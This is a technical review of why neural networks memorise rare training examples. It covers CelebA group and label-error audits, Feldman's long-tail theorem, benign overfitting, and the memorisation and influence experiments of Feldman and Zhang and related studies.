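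A group can go against a correlation without being rare. *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists two "minority groups" in CelebA, blond men and women who are not blond, but the second is the largest of the four groups formed by gender and hair colour, with 44% of the images. "Minority" here means that the group goes against the association between gender and hair colour. Some researchers also make both of these groups rare. *HSFM* (2026) describes a version of CelebA with 5,000 blond women, 5,000 men who are not blond, and 100 images in each of the other two groups. Gender then predicts hair colour correctly for 98% of both women and men, which makes this version a much harsher test than the original dataset.

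The remedy depends on why blond men are hard to classify. If there are too few to learn from, a model needs more pictures of them. If the trouble is that gender predicts hair colour, it may be enough to change the proportions of the existing images, but one would have to balance the four combinations of gender and hair colour, not just the two hair-colour classes. *HSFM* also uses a version of the dataset with equal numbers of blond and non-blond images, in which blond men are still only about 3% of the total and 6% of the blond people.

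The choice of group also affects which theory applies. Feldman's account of memorisation concerns subpopulations with one or a few training examples, and the 1,387 blond men in CelebA's training set are too large a group for that. A blond man in a hat and glasses may belong to a subpopulation that small, but he may be no harder to classify than other blond men.

Balancing by gender could still fail if gender is not what the model has picked up on. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, tested this with heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. They compared the heatmap for each attribute with the heatmap for "male", using a score that is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are two maps, each scaled so that its values sum to 1, the score is

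$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} (M_1)_{ij} (M_2)_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} \left( \frac{(M_1)_{ij} + (M_2)_{ij}}{2} \right)^2}.$$

Blond hair scored 0.72 and wavy hair 0.65. Serianni and colleagues then trained networks on subsets of the data in which the correlation between the attribute and "male" ranged from −0.5 to −0.1. In the full training set, the correlation for blond hair is about −0.31. As the correlation weakened, the overlap with "male" shrank for wavy hair but didn't change for blond hair.

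They suspect that some unlabelled feature is associated with both blond hair and gender, so they expect that methods which rebalance the labelled groups may struggle. Hair length is a plausible candidate, since it is not among the forty attributes and *DDB* (2025) notes that blond hair in CelebA tends to be long and wavy. The evidence is only suggestive, because heatmaps show which region a network relies on but not whether it is responding to colour, shape or texture.

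### Wrong labels in a small group

All of these counts depend on the labels, and nobody outside the labelling company knows how its workers assigned them. Wu and colleagues had two people label the same faces, and also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate images in CelebA, which should have identical labels. For each of the forty attributes, some pairs had contradictory labels, from 10 pairs for eyeglasses to 860 for pointy noses. "Male" differed on 12 pairs and "blond hair" on 112. Of the images in these pairs labelled blond, 7% have a duplicate labelled not blond.

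Their accuracy check covered the twelve attributes that people can label consistently. The "yes" labels were often wrong for several rare attributes, including goatee (57% wrong), necklace (56%) and necktie (30%). For "mouth slightly open", 21% of the "no" labels were wrong, and correcting the attribute raised its share from 48% to 63% of the images. Networks trained on the original labels scored about 86% on the corrected test images, and networks trained on corrected labels scored about 95%. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reports a similar benefit, with a 10% improvement in F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

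Other audits agree that errors are widespread but differ on how many there are:

- For *MAAD-Face* (2020), three people checked 50 "yes" and 50 "no" images for each attribute and agreed with 85% of the labels overall. They accepted 94% of the goatees, against 43% in Wu's audit. With short facial hair, much depends on where one draws the line.
- *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels, and questions whether CelebA is a suitable benchmark for imbalanced classification.
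- Thyagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, used an automatic method and put the number of wrongly labelled images at over 30,000, or about 15%.

For subjective attributes, it is unclear what a correct label would be. Park and He's 2026 audit examines "attractive", a label on which Wu's two annotators disagreed for 377 of 1,000 faces. Women received the label more often than men, but it was more closely tied to looking young and feminine. Among images that best fit the group of attributes containing makeup and youth, CelebA's annotators had labelled 75% of the women and 28% of the men attractive. Among those that best fit the group containing facial hair and signs of age, they had labelled 6% of the women and 10% of the men attractive. A model that predicts this label accurately will reproduce the annotators' standard of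 attractiveness.

Even a low error rate can change the make-up of a small group if the mislabelled faces come from a much larger one. Wu's team found that 4.2% of the faces labelled male were women. At that rate, the whole training set would have about 2,870 women labelled male. If 24% of them are blond, like other women, then about 690 of the 1,387 "blond men" are women, or half the group. That is probably too high, because if half the group were ordinary blond women, Hooker's networks would have recognised about 40% of it from the women alone, but they recognised only 37%. The duplicates suggest a much lower figure. If the 12 contradictory pairs were the only errors, about 3% of the group would be women, although this misses any face that annotators labelled wrongly both times.

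Errors in hair-colour labels could matter just as much. There are 48 times as many men labelled not blond as men labelled blond, so if 1% of the men labelled not blond are really blond, the blond group is missing about 670 images. The true rate could be higher, since the *MAAD-Face* evaluators judged three of their 50 "not blond" faces to be blond. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) selected 3,839 training images, many of which looked ambiguous, and an automatic check with BLIP, a model that relates images to text, contradicted the labels of 1,679.

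The test set has only 180 images labelled as blond men, so each one accounts for more than half a percentage point of a model's accuracy on this group. If 6% of the men in these images are not blond, a model that classified every face correctly would score 94% on the group.

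## Why a learner may have to memorise rare examples

Neural networks usually predict the given label for almost all of their training images, even when that label is wrong. Classical statistics gives no reason to want this, since a good method should learn the general pattern and ignore the oddities. Techniques that push a model to do so are called regularisation. A well-regularised network should not fit the label of a bus marked "sheep", because doing so makes the model more complicated and doesn't help it classify other buses.

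Feldman explains memorisation by the long tail. If many kinds of example are rare, a learner (any procedure that turns a training set into a model) has to memorise single examples to do well on new ones, and it will inevitably memorise some useless examples too.

### Measuring memorisation

Feldman defines memorisation by comparing two training runs. Let $A$ be the learner, $S$ the training set, $x_i$ an image in it and $y_i$ the image's label. Write $S^{\setminus i}$ for the training set without that example. The memorisation score is

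$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $h$ is the model that comes out of training. The probabilities reflect the random parts of training, such as the initial weights. An ordinary photograph of a bus has a score near zero, because models get it right whether or not it was in the training set. If models get a photograph of an articulated bus right 98% of the time after training on it and 10% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.88. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score exceeds some fixed value such as 0.5.

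This kind of memorisation involves only the label, so a network can do it without storing the picture. Memorising differs from fitting, which means giving the right answer on a training example. A network can fit thousands of ordinary bus images without memorising any of them.

An image left out of training is like a test image, so the average memorisation score over the training set equals the expected generalisation gap, apart from a negligible difference caused by training on one fewer example. A network with 100% training accuracy and 78% test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.22.

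### What a single example reveals

Feldman illustrates the main argument with a hypothetical world that has only two kinds of subpopulation. Half of all images come from 5,000 atypical subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in 10,000. The other half come from 50 million outlier subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in 100 million. The training set has 10,000 images.

About 1,840 of the atypical subpopulations will appear exactly once in the training set. About 5,000 more images will come from outlier subpopulations, nearly every one from a different subpopulation. The learner will have about 6,840 singletons, of which 27% are atypical, and it can't tell from the counts which ones those are.

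The subpopulations of the atypical singletons account for 18% of future images, while those of the 5,000 outliers account for one in 20,000. A learner that knew these frequencies could skip the outliers with almost no increase in error, but one that doesn't has a 27% chance of discarding a useful example each time it skips a singleton. Memorising an outlier does no harm in this example, so the best policy is to memorise everything. With two classes and randomly assigned labels, a learner that fits only half of its training set has an error rate at least 13 percentage points above the best possible.

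Feldman calculates, however, that a learner using standard generalisation guarantees to decide how much to memorise would fit none of the singletons. These guarantees must hold for every possible data distribution, including those in which all the singletons are outliers and fitting them is useless.

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020), by Brown, Bun and colleagues, takes the example further, using $2^n$ subpopulations for $n$ training examples. The outliers are then so rare that learning them has essentially no value, yet they still look the same as useful singletons. The paper also extends the argument from labels to inputs by constructing problems in which an accurate learner must retain information about whole training examples.

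### The theorem

The general model has $N$ subpopulations, and for now each one is a single point that can appear repeatedly. The learner doesn't know which subpopulations are common. To model this, Feldman draws a frequency for each one at random from a list of possible frequencies, called the frequency prior, and rescales the draws so that they add up to 1. A separate random process assigns the labels and represents whatever the learner knows about them in advance.

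Let $\text{err}(A)$ be the learner's expected error on new examples, averaged over all these random choices, and let $\text{opt}$ be the lowest error that any learner could reach. Then

$$\text{err}(A) \;\ge\; \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ does not fit}\big].$$

The cost of each unfitted singleton is $\tau_1$, which is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once in the training set. For a subpopulation that appeared $\ell$ times, the expected frequency is

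$$\tau_\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^{\ell+1}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^{\ell}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\right]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation drawn from the rescaled prior. The full theorem adds a similar term for subpopulations that appeared twice, three times and so on.

The proof goes as follows.

1. If a subpopulation has frequency $\alpha$, the chance that it fills $\ell$ particular places in the training set and none of the others is $\alpha^\ell(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}$. By Bayes' rule, seeing it $\ell$ times multiplies the probability of each possible $\alpha$ by this factor. The mean of the updated distribution is $\tau_\ell$.
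2. The other training examples give no further information about $\alpha$, because Feldman draws the frequencies independently. The labels give none either, since the process that assigns them ignores frequency.
3. A model's expected error is a sum over subpopulations of the chance that it gets the subpopulation wrong times the subpopulation's expected frequency. Getting wrong a subpopulation that appeared $\ell$ times therefore adds $\tau_\ell$.
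4. For subpopulations that never appeared, the best anyone can do is guess the most likely label. The lowest possible error comes from making these guesses and fitting everything else, so each unfitted example adds its $\tau_\ell$ on top of $\text{opt}$.

The best learner never uses the frequency prior, so it doesn't need to know how long the tail is. The comparison with $\text{opt}$ also matters, because much of learning theory instead compares a model with a perfect predictor. That comparison isn't informative when even the best learner must guess on a large part of the data.

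### A Zipf distribution in numbers

Suppose there are 50,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies and 50,000 training examples. The expected counts are roughly these.

| Times in training set | Subpopulations | Share of training examples | Share of future examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37,300 | 0% | 17% |
| 1 | 8,500 | 17% | 8% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 8% | 4% |
| 3 or more | 2,200 | 75% | 71% |

Feldman gives $\tau_1 \approx 0.47/n$, so a subpopulation that appeared once will account for about one in 106,000 future examples on average. That share is small, but it is about five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation, $0.09/n$, and 8,500 subpopulations appeared once.

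With ten equally common classes and unpredictable labels, a learner that doesn't memorise the singletons can only guess, and gets 90% of them wrong. The cost is

$$0.17n \times 0.9 \times \frac{0.47}{n} \approx 0.07,$$

or seven percentage points. The best learner already has an error of about 15%, since it must guess on the 17% of future examples whose subpopulations it has never encountered. Refusing to memorise would raise the error from 15% to 22%. With only two classes, the optimum is 8.5% and the cost is four points.

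### When memorising gains almost nothing

The number of singletons in a dataset doesn't determine whether they are worth memorising. Feldman proves that ignoring them adds negligible generalisation error if no subpopulation has a frequency anywhere near $1/n$.

Suppose again that there are 50,000 training examples, and that 17% of all data come from outliers. The gap is wide enough to meet Feldman's condition if every outlier subpopulation has a frequency below one in five billion and every other subpopulation has a frequency above about one in 1,900. Around 17% of the training examples would still be singletons, as in the Zipf case, but a learner that ignored all of them would lose at most $1/n$, or 0.002 percentage points, of accuracy.

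In the other direction, Feldman shows that $\tau_1$ is at least $1/(5n)$ times the share of the data that comes from subpopulations with frequencies between $1/(3n)$ and $2/n$. A dataset can have subpopulations in this range without having a long tail. For example, with 50,000 equally common subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, every singleton would be worth memorising. A long tail such as Zipf's guarantees that some subpopulations fall in the range for any training set size up to the number of subpopulations. Collecting more data makes atypical examples common and turns some outliers into atypical examples.

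### Wrong labels and photographs that never repeat

Real labels contain errors, so Feldman extends the theorem to noisy labels. The extension gives each singleton a margin, which is the probability that its observed label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative, or zero if that difference is negative.

$$\text{conf} = \max\Big\{0,\; \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i] - \max_{y \neq y_i} \Pr[f(x_i) = y]\Big\}$$

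Here $f$ is the true labelling and the probabilities take the whole training set into account. (The paper prints "min" in place of the first "max", which must be a mistake, because with "min" the margin could never be positive and the theorem would be trivial.) Each unfitted singleton now adds $\tau_1$ times its margin to the error.

Suppose someone replaces 20% of the labels in the ten-class example with random ones. An observed label is then right 82% of the time, because some random replacements are right by luck, and each of the other nine classes has a 2% chance of being the true one. The margin between these probabilities is 0.8, so not memorising adds about six percentage points of error instead of seven. The learner should still fit every singleton, although 18% of their labels are wrong.

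This argument covers only singletons. If a mislabelled image belongs to a common subpopulation, a learner can infer the right label from the other examples, and fitting the wrong one can do harm. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after randomising 20% to 80% of the labels. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the networks had fitted the random labels, then fell. Even for singletons the margin can be zero, and the theorem gives no reason to fit labels as unreliable as Wu's team found CelebA's "goatee" labels to be.

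Two photographs are almost never identical, so one could change a model's answers on its training images alone without affecting its accuracy on new images. Memorising a picture of an articulated bus therefore helps only if it also changes the model's answers on other articulated buses.

Feldman calls this link subpopulation coupling. It compares the distribution of the model's answers on a training image, from a subpopulation that appeared $\ell$ times, with the distribution on a random image from the same subpopulation. If the two differ by at most $1 - \lambda_\ell$ in total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event), the theorem holds with $\lambda_\ell \tau_\ell$ in place of $\tau_\ell$. At $\lambda_1 = 1$ the two distributions match and the guaranteed extra error stays at seven points, while at $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ it falls to about three and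 a half.

Some learners clearly have strong coupling. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image, has $\lambda = 1$ if each subpopulation forms a tight, separate cluster. Feldman also proves strong coupling for linear classifiers that separate the classes by a wide margin, provided the subpopulations point in nearly perpendicular directions. The number of dimensions in his example of such data grows roughly as $n^2$, which means billions for 50,000 images. The final layer of an image network usually has at most a few thousand. Neural networks may not need to meet this condition to have strong coupling, but the case that they have it rests on experiments and on their resemblance to these simpler methods.

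### Unequal costs for different groups

Regularisation and compression tend to limit memorisation, and differential privacy does so by definition. Feldman calculates how much accuracy a learner loses when no example may have a memorisation score above 0.5. If a ten-class learner would guess a singleton's label correctly 10% of the time without training on it, it can be right at most 60% of the time after training on it. The loss of accuracy depends on the group that the examples come from.

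| Group | Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Added by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| Small | 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| Large and varied | 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If one training set combines the large group with the small one, the small group loses more than twice as many points under the same limit. This happens even if the small group is no harder in any other way, because it has fewer examples of each subpopulation, so a larger share of its examples are singletons. A group that is as large as another but more varied has the same disadvantage.

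Relative to its original error, the large group is hurt more by the limit. Its error nearly doubles, from 1.8% to 3.3%, while the small group's rises by about a third, from 11.3% to 14.8%. Claims that limited memorisation hurts small groups more are based on the increase in percentage points.

The theory could also apply to a group as large as the blond men in CelebA. If they vary as much as blond women, who have 16 times as many images, a larger share of the men's images will be singletons. Feldman suggests regularising or compressing less for groups that lose more accuracy, which requires knowing who is in which group.

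### How much depends on the assumptions

The seven-point loss assumes that a singleton's label is unpredictable from the other examples. *Memorize to Generalize* (Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi, 2022) describes this as an assumption that the labels of different subpopulations are essentially independent. The assumption is exact for randomly assigned labels but doubtful for photographs. An articulated bus looks a lot like other buses, and a model that has learned about those may recognise it. If the other examples let a learner predict 90% of the singletons' labels, it would fit those without memorising them, and would lose 0.8 points by refusing to memorise the rest. Feldman's theorem would still hold, but few singletons would be left unfitted. Feldman adds that labels can be unpredictable in practice even when a simple rule exists, if the learner lacks the computing power to find it.

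Subpopulations depend on how the learner represents images as well as on the data, so better representations could reduce the need to memorise. If a network represents a bus by its wheels, doors and rows of windows, an articulated bus may fall into the same subpopulation as other buses. As a rough illustration, the table above shows that going from 25,000 subpopulations to 5,000 with the same 50,000 examples cuts the lowest possible error from 10.7% to 1.8% and halves the extra error from limited memorisation. The share of singletons falls from 12% to 2%.

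Feldman also assumes that an example helps only with its own subpopulation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, study a case where this fails. Each of their examples combines a few features, some common and some rare, and its label is a weighted sum of them. Most examples contain at most one rare feature. The learner can work out the weights of the common features from their many appearances and attribute the rest of the label to the rare one, so a single appearance of a rare feature is often enough to learn its weight. The learner can then predict the label of an example that combines several rare features never seen together in training. If $t$ rare features appeared once each and the noise in the labels has variance $\sigma^2$, the added error is at most about $\sigma^2 t$.

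Zhou and colleagues found something similar in small networks trained to add three handwritten characters, some of which appeared only once in training. Networks that had memorised these rare characters could handle new combinations, but only if they processed each character separately before adding. This supports Feldman's theory in that memorising one example can help with far more than its own subpopulation. It also limits the theory, because a learner that can recombine what it knows doesn't have to memorise every rare combination.

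The effect of ignoring singletons also depends heavily on the prior. If frequencies are proportional to $1/r^2$ instead of Zipf's $1/r$, with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples as before, $\tau_1$ barely changes and is about $0.5/n$. But only 0.3% of the examples are singletons, and ignoring them raises a ten-class learner's error by about 0.14 percentage points. The counts from SUN and PASCAL VOC make a long tail plausible, but they cover object classes and keypoint patterns, while the theorem's frequencies are those of whatever subpopulations a given network distinguishes.

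In the model, counts are also the only clue to whether a singleton is an outlier. But a person can suspect that a bus dressed as a whale is unusual after seeing just one. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise current work for lumping atypical examples together with noise, so that methods meant to suppress noise also discard examples that fairness depends on. Any method that can use the images themselves to tell atypical examples from noise weakens Feldman's conclusion that a learner must memorise outliers, but not the case for memorising atypical examples.

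Feldman and Zhang tested several of the theory's predictions in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a simpler test, which compares networks trained on ImageNet-LT with and without a penalty that blocks memorisation. With the penalty, networks failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while accuracy on larger classes sometimes improved. This is what one would expect if memorising matters most where examples are scarce. It is weaker evidence about singletons, because a penalty strong enough to stop a network learning a class of 79 images may also block other kinds of learning.

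### Is a perfect fit merely harmless?

A model interpolates when it fits its training data exactly, including the noise. Many theorists have tried to explain why interpolation does so little harm, without appealing to long tails. The idea is called "benign overfitting" or "harmless interpolation", and the second name comes from *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019), by Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and Sahai.

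Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when it happens for linear models. With more parameters than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and they study the one with the smallest norm. The noise in the labels has to end up somewhere in those weights. If the inputs vary a lot in a few directions and only slightly in a great many others, most of the noise spreads over the many slight directions, where it hardly affects predictions. Up to constant factors, the error due to noise is

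$$\sigma^2 \left( \frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R} \right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $k$ is the number of important directions and $R$ is the effective number of unimportant ones. With 1,000 examples, ten important directions and 100,000 unimportant ones, the bracket comes to 0.02, so a perfect fit to noisy labels does almost no harm. The conditions are still under study. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that the answer can be very different for Gaussian and non-Gaussian data when one measures the size of the weights in another way.

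Feldman replies that the theory shows why interpolating can be harmless, but not why the most accurate classifiers on standard image datasets do it. For the problems in these papers, some methods that don't interpolate do just as well or better. Another suggestion is that interpolation makes training faster. Feldman doubts this, because fitting the data exactly doesn't seem to change training speed much, and because nearest-neighbour methods and boosting also tend to interpolate although they don't use the same training algorithm.

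Belkin (2021), one of the main contributors to the view that interpolation is harmless, writes in the survey *Fit without fear* that it "is not necessary for good generalization". Practitioners often stop training before the model fits the training data perfectly, and for some models a little regularisation is provably better. Belkin finds it remarkable that interpolating models come so close to the best.

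The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because interpolation, which means fitting the training data perfectly, differs from label memorisation. Feldman's theorem for noisy labels doesn't require a perfect fit, and a network can memorise heavily without one. Feldman cites a network that reached 91% training accuracy on ImageNet with random labels. It hadn't interpolated, but it could only have got those labels right by memorising them. *ResMem* (2023) summarises the debate as one group showing that memorisation can be sufficient for good generalisation and another showing that it can be necessary.

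Cheng and colleagues found a kind of necessity without any long tail. They studied linear regression with more parameters than examples and asked how large the training error can be before predictions suffer. When the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is small, the limit is about

$$\frac{\sigma^4}{\sigma^2 + 1 - 1/\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the number of parameters per example. With $\gamma = 2$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, this is 0.0002, a fiftieth of the noise variance. The best model must therefore fit the labels much more closely than their noise would seem to justify. The reason resembles Feldman's margin: when data are scarce and labels are mostly right, ignoring part of a label discards more information than noise. An exact fit is still slightly worse than the optimum, as Belkin's position would suggest.

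The experiments by Arpit and colleagues look like the most direct evidence against Feldman's argument. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with real labels and with random ones, using six kinds of regularisation at many strengths. Several kinds, above all dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), greatly reduced the networks' ability to fit random labels without lowering accuracy on real validation images. This suggests that networks don't need to memorise.

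Feldman points out that nearly all of these regularised networks still reached almost perfect training accuracy on the real labels, but at most 78% test accuracy. Given the link between memorisation and the generalisation gap, this means their average memorisation score was about 0.2 or more. So although dropout had stopped them from memorising all the labels in a random dataset, they still memorised about a fifth of the real labels. Only two techniques, both of which corrupt the input images, lowered training accuracy to around 97%. With those two, networks that were worse at fitting random labels also had lower test accuracy.

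The first half of this reply is convincing, since the gap between training and test accuracy can't arise without memorisation. The second half relies on two techniques, and corrupting the images could lower test accuracy for reasons unrelated to memorising. To show that memorising a rare example helps with others like it, one has to train the network without that example and see which test images it then gets wrong.

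## Experiments on what networks memorise and what they gain by it

Computing memorisation scores directly, by training networks with and without each example, would take far too long for a whole dataset. Estimating one score with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes on the order of $1/0.1^2 = 100$ training runs, and each run leaves out only one example. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, has 50,000 training images, so scoring them all would take about five million runs. Feldman and Zhang needed about four hours on one graphics processor to train a CIFAR-100 network, so all the runs would take over 2,000 years on that processor.

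Their method in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* is to leave out many examples at once.

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set.
2. Train a network on it and record its answers on every training and test image.
3. Repeat this 4,000 times for CIFAR-100 and for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 2,000 times for ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.
4. For each training example, compare the networks that had it with those that did not.

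If $I_k$ is the subset that network $h_k$ trained on, the estimated memorisation score of example $i$ is

$$\Pr_k[h_k(x_i) = y_i \mid i \in I_k] \;-\; \Pr_k[h_k(x_i) = y_i \mid i \notin I_k],$$

where $k$ is a random choice among the trained networks. Every network now contributes to the score of every example. About 2,800 of the CIFAR-100 networks have trained on any given image and 1,200 have not, which keeps the standard error of a score below about 0.017. For ImageNet the figure is 0.024. The method is still expensive, since the ImageNet networks took about 100,000 hours on machines with eight processors each.

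Training each network on 70% of the data is a compromise. A larger share would bring the estimate closer to the original definition but leave fewer networks trained without each example. The scores therefore describe networks that had less data than usual. On CIFAR-100 these networks reached a test accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 76% for networks trained on the full set. Since the average memorisation score equals the generalisation gap, the estimates average about 0.28, while the true scores would average about 0.24.

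### Removing the memorised images

About 32% of ImageNet's training images have a memorisation score of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 images, or 36%, score at least 0.25. Feldman and Zhang looked through the images and found that those with scores near zero are typical of their class, while those with scores near one are atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

They then retrained ImageNet networks without the memorised 32% of training images. Test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, against 2.6 points when they removed the same number of random images. The 0.8-point difference equals 400 of the 50,000 test images and is based on only five training runs per setting.

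Two features of this comparison narrow the gap between the effects of removing memorised images and removing random ones. A random third of the training set contains about a third of the memorised images, and the memorised third contains mislabelled images that don't help a network. But a gap could also appear without any rare subpopulations, because an image near the border between two classes may be hard to predict and still help a network to place that border. The removal test therefore shows that memorised images help at least as much as random ones, but not that they help in the way Feldman's theory describes.

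### Pairs of similar images

If a memorised image is the only one from its subpopulation, training on it should sharply raise accuracy on test images from that subpopulation and do little for the rest. Feldman and Zhang looked for this effect by estimating influence, the change in accuracy on a given test image caused by including a given training image. They needed no extra training, because they could put a test image in place of $x_i$ in the formula above. They counted a pair as high-influence if the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25, its influence on the test image was at least 0.15, and both images had the same label.

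| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images that appear in only one pair | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

On each dataset, about nine in ten of the affected test images depend on a single training image. This matters because Feldman's argument for memorising useless examples applies to singletons.

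The pairs involve only a small share of the memorised images. In CIFAR-100, at most 1,015 of 18,099, or 6%, noticeably affect any test image. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), some memorised examples are noise and others are so rare that no test example resembles them.

The theory also predicts few pairs. In Feldman's Zipf example, a singleton's subpopulation makes up about $0.47/n$ of future data. CIFAR-100 has a fifth as many test images as training images, so only about one singleton in eleven should have a counterpart in the test set. If all 18,099 memorised images were singletons of this kind, there would be about 1,700 pairs, not far from the 1,015 found. The same rough calculation for ImageNet gives about 7,500, far more than the 1,641 found. Wrong labels, influences below the threshold, and subpopulations that a network can partly predict from others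 would all lower the count.

The most direct test of the theory was to train 100 networks without the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs it fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, so accuracy on the other 9,112 test images barely changed. This is strong evidence for subpopulation coupling, the assumption that memorising an image changes a network's predictions on similar images.

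The 2.5-point loss is specific to this test set, because Feldman and Zhang selected the training images for having counterparts in it. On a fresh test set, the same images would have fewer counterparts and removing them would cause a smaller loss, although other memorised images would have counterparts there.

### Near-duplicates and thresholds

Some of the pairs are artefacts of how people collected the images. Influences above 0.4 almost always come from near-duplicates or from photographs taken in the same session, and CIFAR-100 has many of these. More than 80% of the influences are below 0.4, and most of those pairs show similar-looking objects in unrelated photographs. But the near-duplicates have larger influences, so if they made up a fifth of the CIFAR-100 pairs, they would account for at least a third of the 2.38 points, assuming that the influences add up.

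*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, by Becker, Konrad and colleagues, tests a penalty that suppresses memorisation. The penalty lowers test accuracy on CIFAR-100, but lowers it less on ciFAIR-100, where new pictures replace the test images that duplicate training images. So part of the benefit of memorising on CIFAR-100 comes from duplicates, and part remains without them.

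The choice of thresholds doesn't seem to affect the results much. Feldman and Zhang split their CIFAR-100 networks into two halves of 2,000 and selected pairs from each half separately. They got 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each set also appeared in the other. They chose a threshold of 0.15 partly because the selection was this stable there and much less stable around 0.1. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) uses the same memorisation cutoff of 0.25, which it calls "rather arbitrary", and finds similar trends with 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. In its experiments, networks memorised a larger share of the examples as the number of classes grew.

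Which images a network memorises depends only moderately on its design. Three other designs memorised largely the same CIFAR-100 images as ResNet50, the standard image network used for the main results, and the overlap was smaller when their accuracy differed more from ResNet50's. All of these networks were well below the best of their time, because training thousands of top models would have taken too much computation. A more accurate network would correctly classify more images without having trained on them, so it would have less to memorise.

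Feldman and Zhang tested three datasets with classes of roughly equal size, so any long tail in them lies mainly inside the classes. They did not test SUN, PASCAL VOC or CelebA, and nobody has matched the tails counted in SUN and PASCAL VOC to the images a network memorises. *Datamodels* (2022), a study of how predictions depend on training data, says the experiments give the theory "some empirical support". That seems a fair description of the ImageNet results, but the CIFAR-100 results are stronger.

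### Where in the network it happens

Most of the computation for the estimates goes into training whole networks, so Feldman and Zhang tried training one ResNet50 on all of CIFAR-100, keeping its internal representation of each image, and retraining only the last layer on the random subsets. This was 720 times faster. The last layer has over 200,000 weights, so in principle it could memorise labels.

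The retrained layers memorised almost nothing. Only 38 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full networks. There were 457 high-influence pairs, and in most of them the two images looked nothing alike. The retrained layers reached 75.8% test accuracy, as good as the original network, although they were trained on only 70% of the images.

Leaving an articulated bus out of the last layer's training set changed nothing, because the layers below had already trained on every image and had learned to place that bus near other buses. The experiment shows that a network stores most of what it memorises before the last layer, so retraining the last layer alone can't measure memorisation.

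Becker's group assigned each ImageNet training image one of 100,000 labels at random. To each layer of a network they attached a small extra layer, called a head, and trained it to predict these labels from that layer's representation of the image. The heads' training didn't affect the rest of the network, which trained only on the correct class labels. A random label has nothing to do with the picture, so a head can succeed only if the representation still identifies individual images. Heads on the first of the network's twelve layers got nearly every random label wrong, while those on the last layer got about 70% right.

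*Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) reports that language models show a related pattern in text classification, with later layers more involved in memorising when a model generalises better on the task.

### Tests on other data and other kinds of training

Feldman and Zhang judged by eye whether memorised images were atypical. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, looked for a measurable sign of atypicality in text. One of their datasets, SST-2, contains sentences from film reviews and labels both the sentences and the phrases within them as positive or negative. On average, 23% of the phrases in a negative sentence are positive. The share was 36% in the 10% of negative sentences that the model memorised most, and 15% in the 10% it memorised least. Among positive sentences, the share of positive phrases was instead lower in the most memorised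 than in the least memorised. One heavily memorised negative review begins as though it were praise: "This is a monumental achievement in practically every facet of inept filmmaking".

Zheng and Jiang found that removing the most memorised 30% of the SST-2 training sentences lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for removing random sentences. SST-2 has only 1,821 test sentences, so the difference is about 13 sentences. Removing memorised examples also caused larger drops on two other language tasks. Zheng and Jiang used a different estimate of memorisation, which calculates how the model would change if an example counted slightly less in training. This is less direct than retraining, but its agreement with the earlier findings is useful because the method is different.

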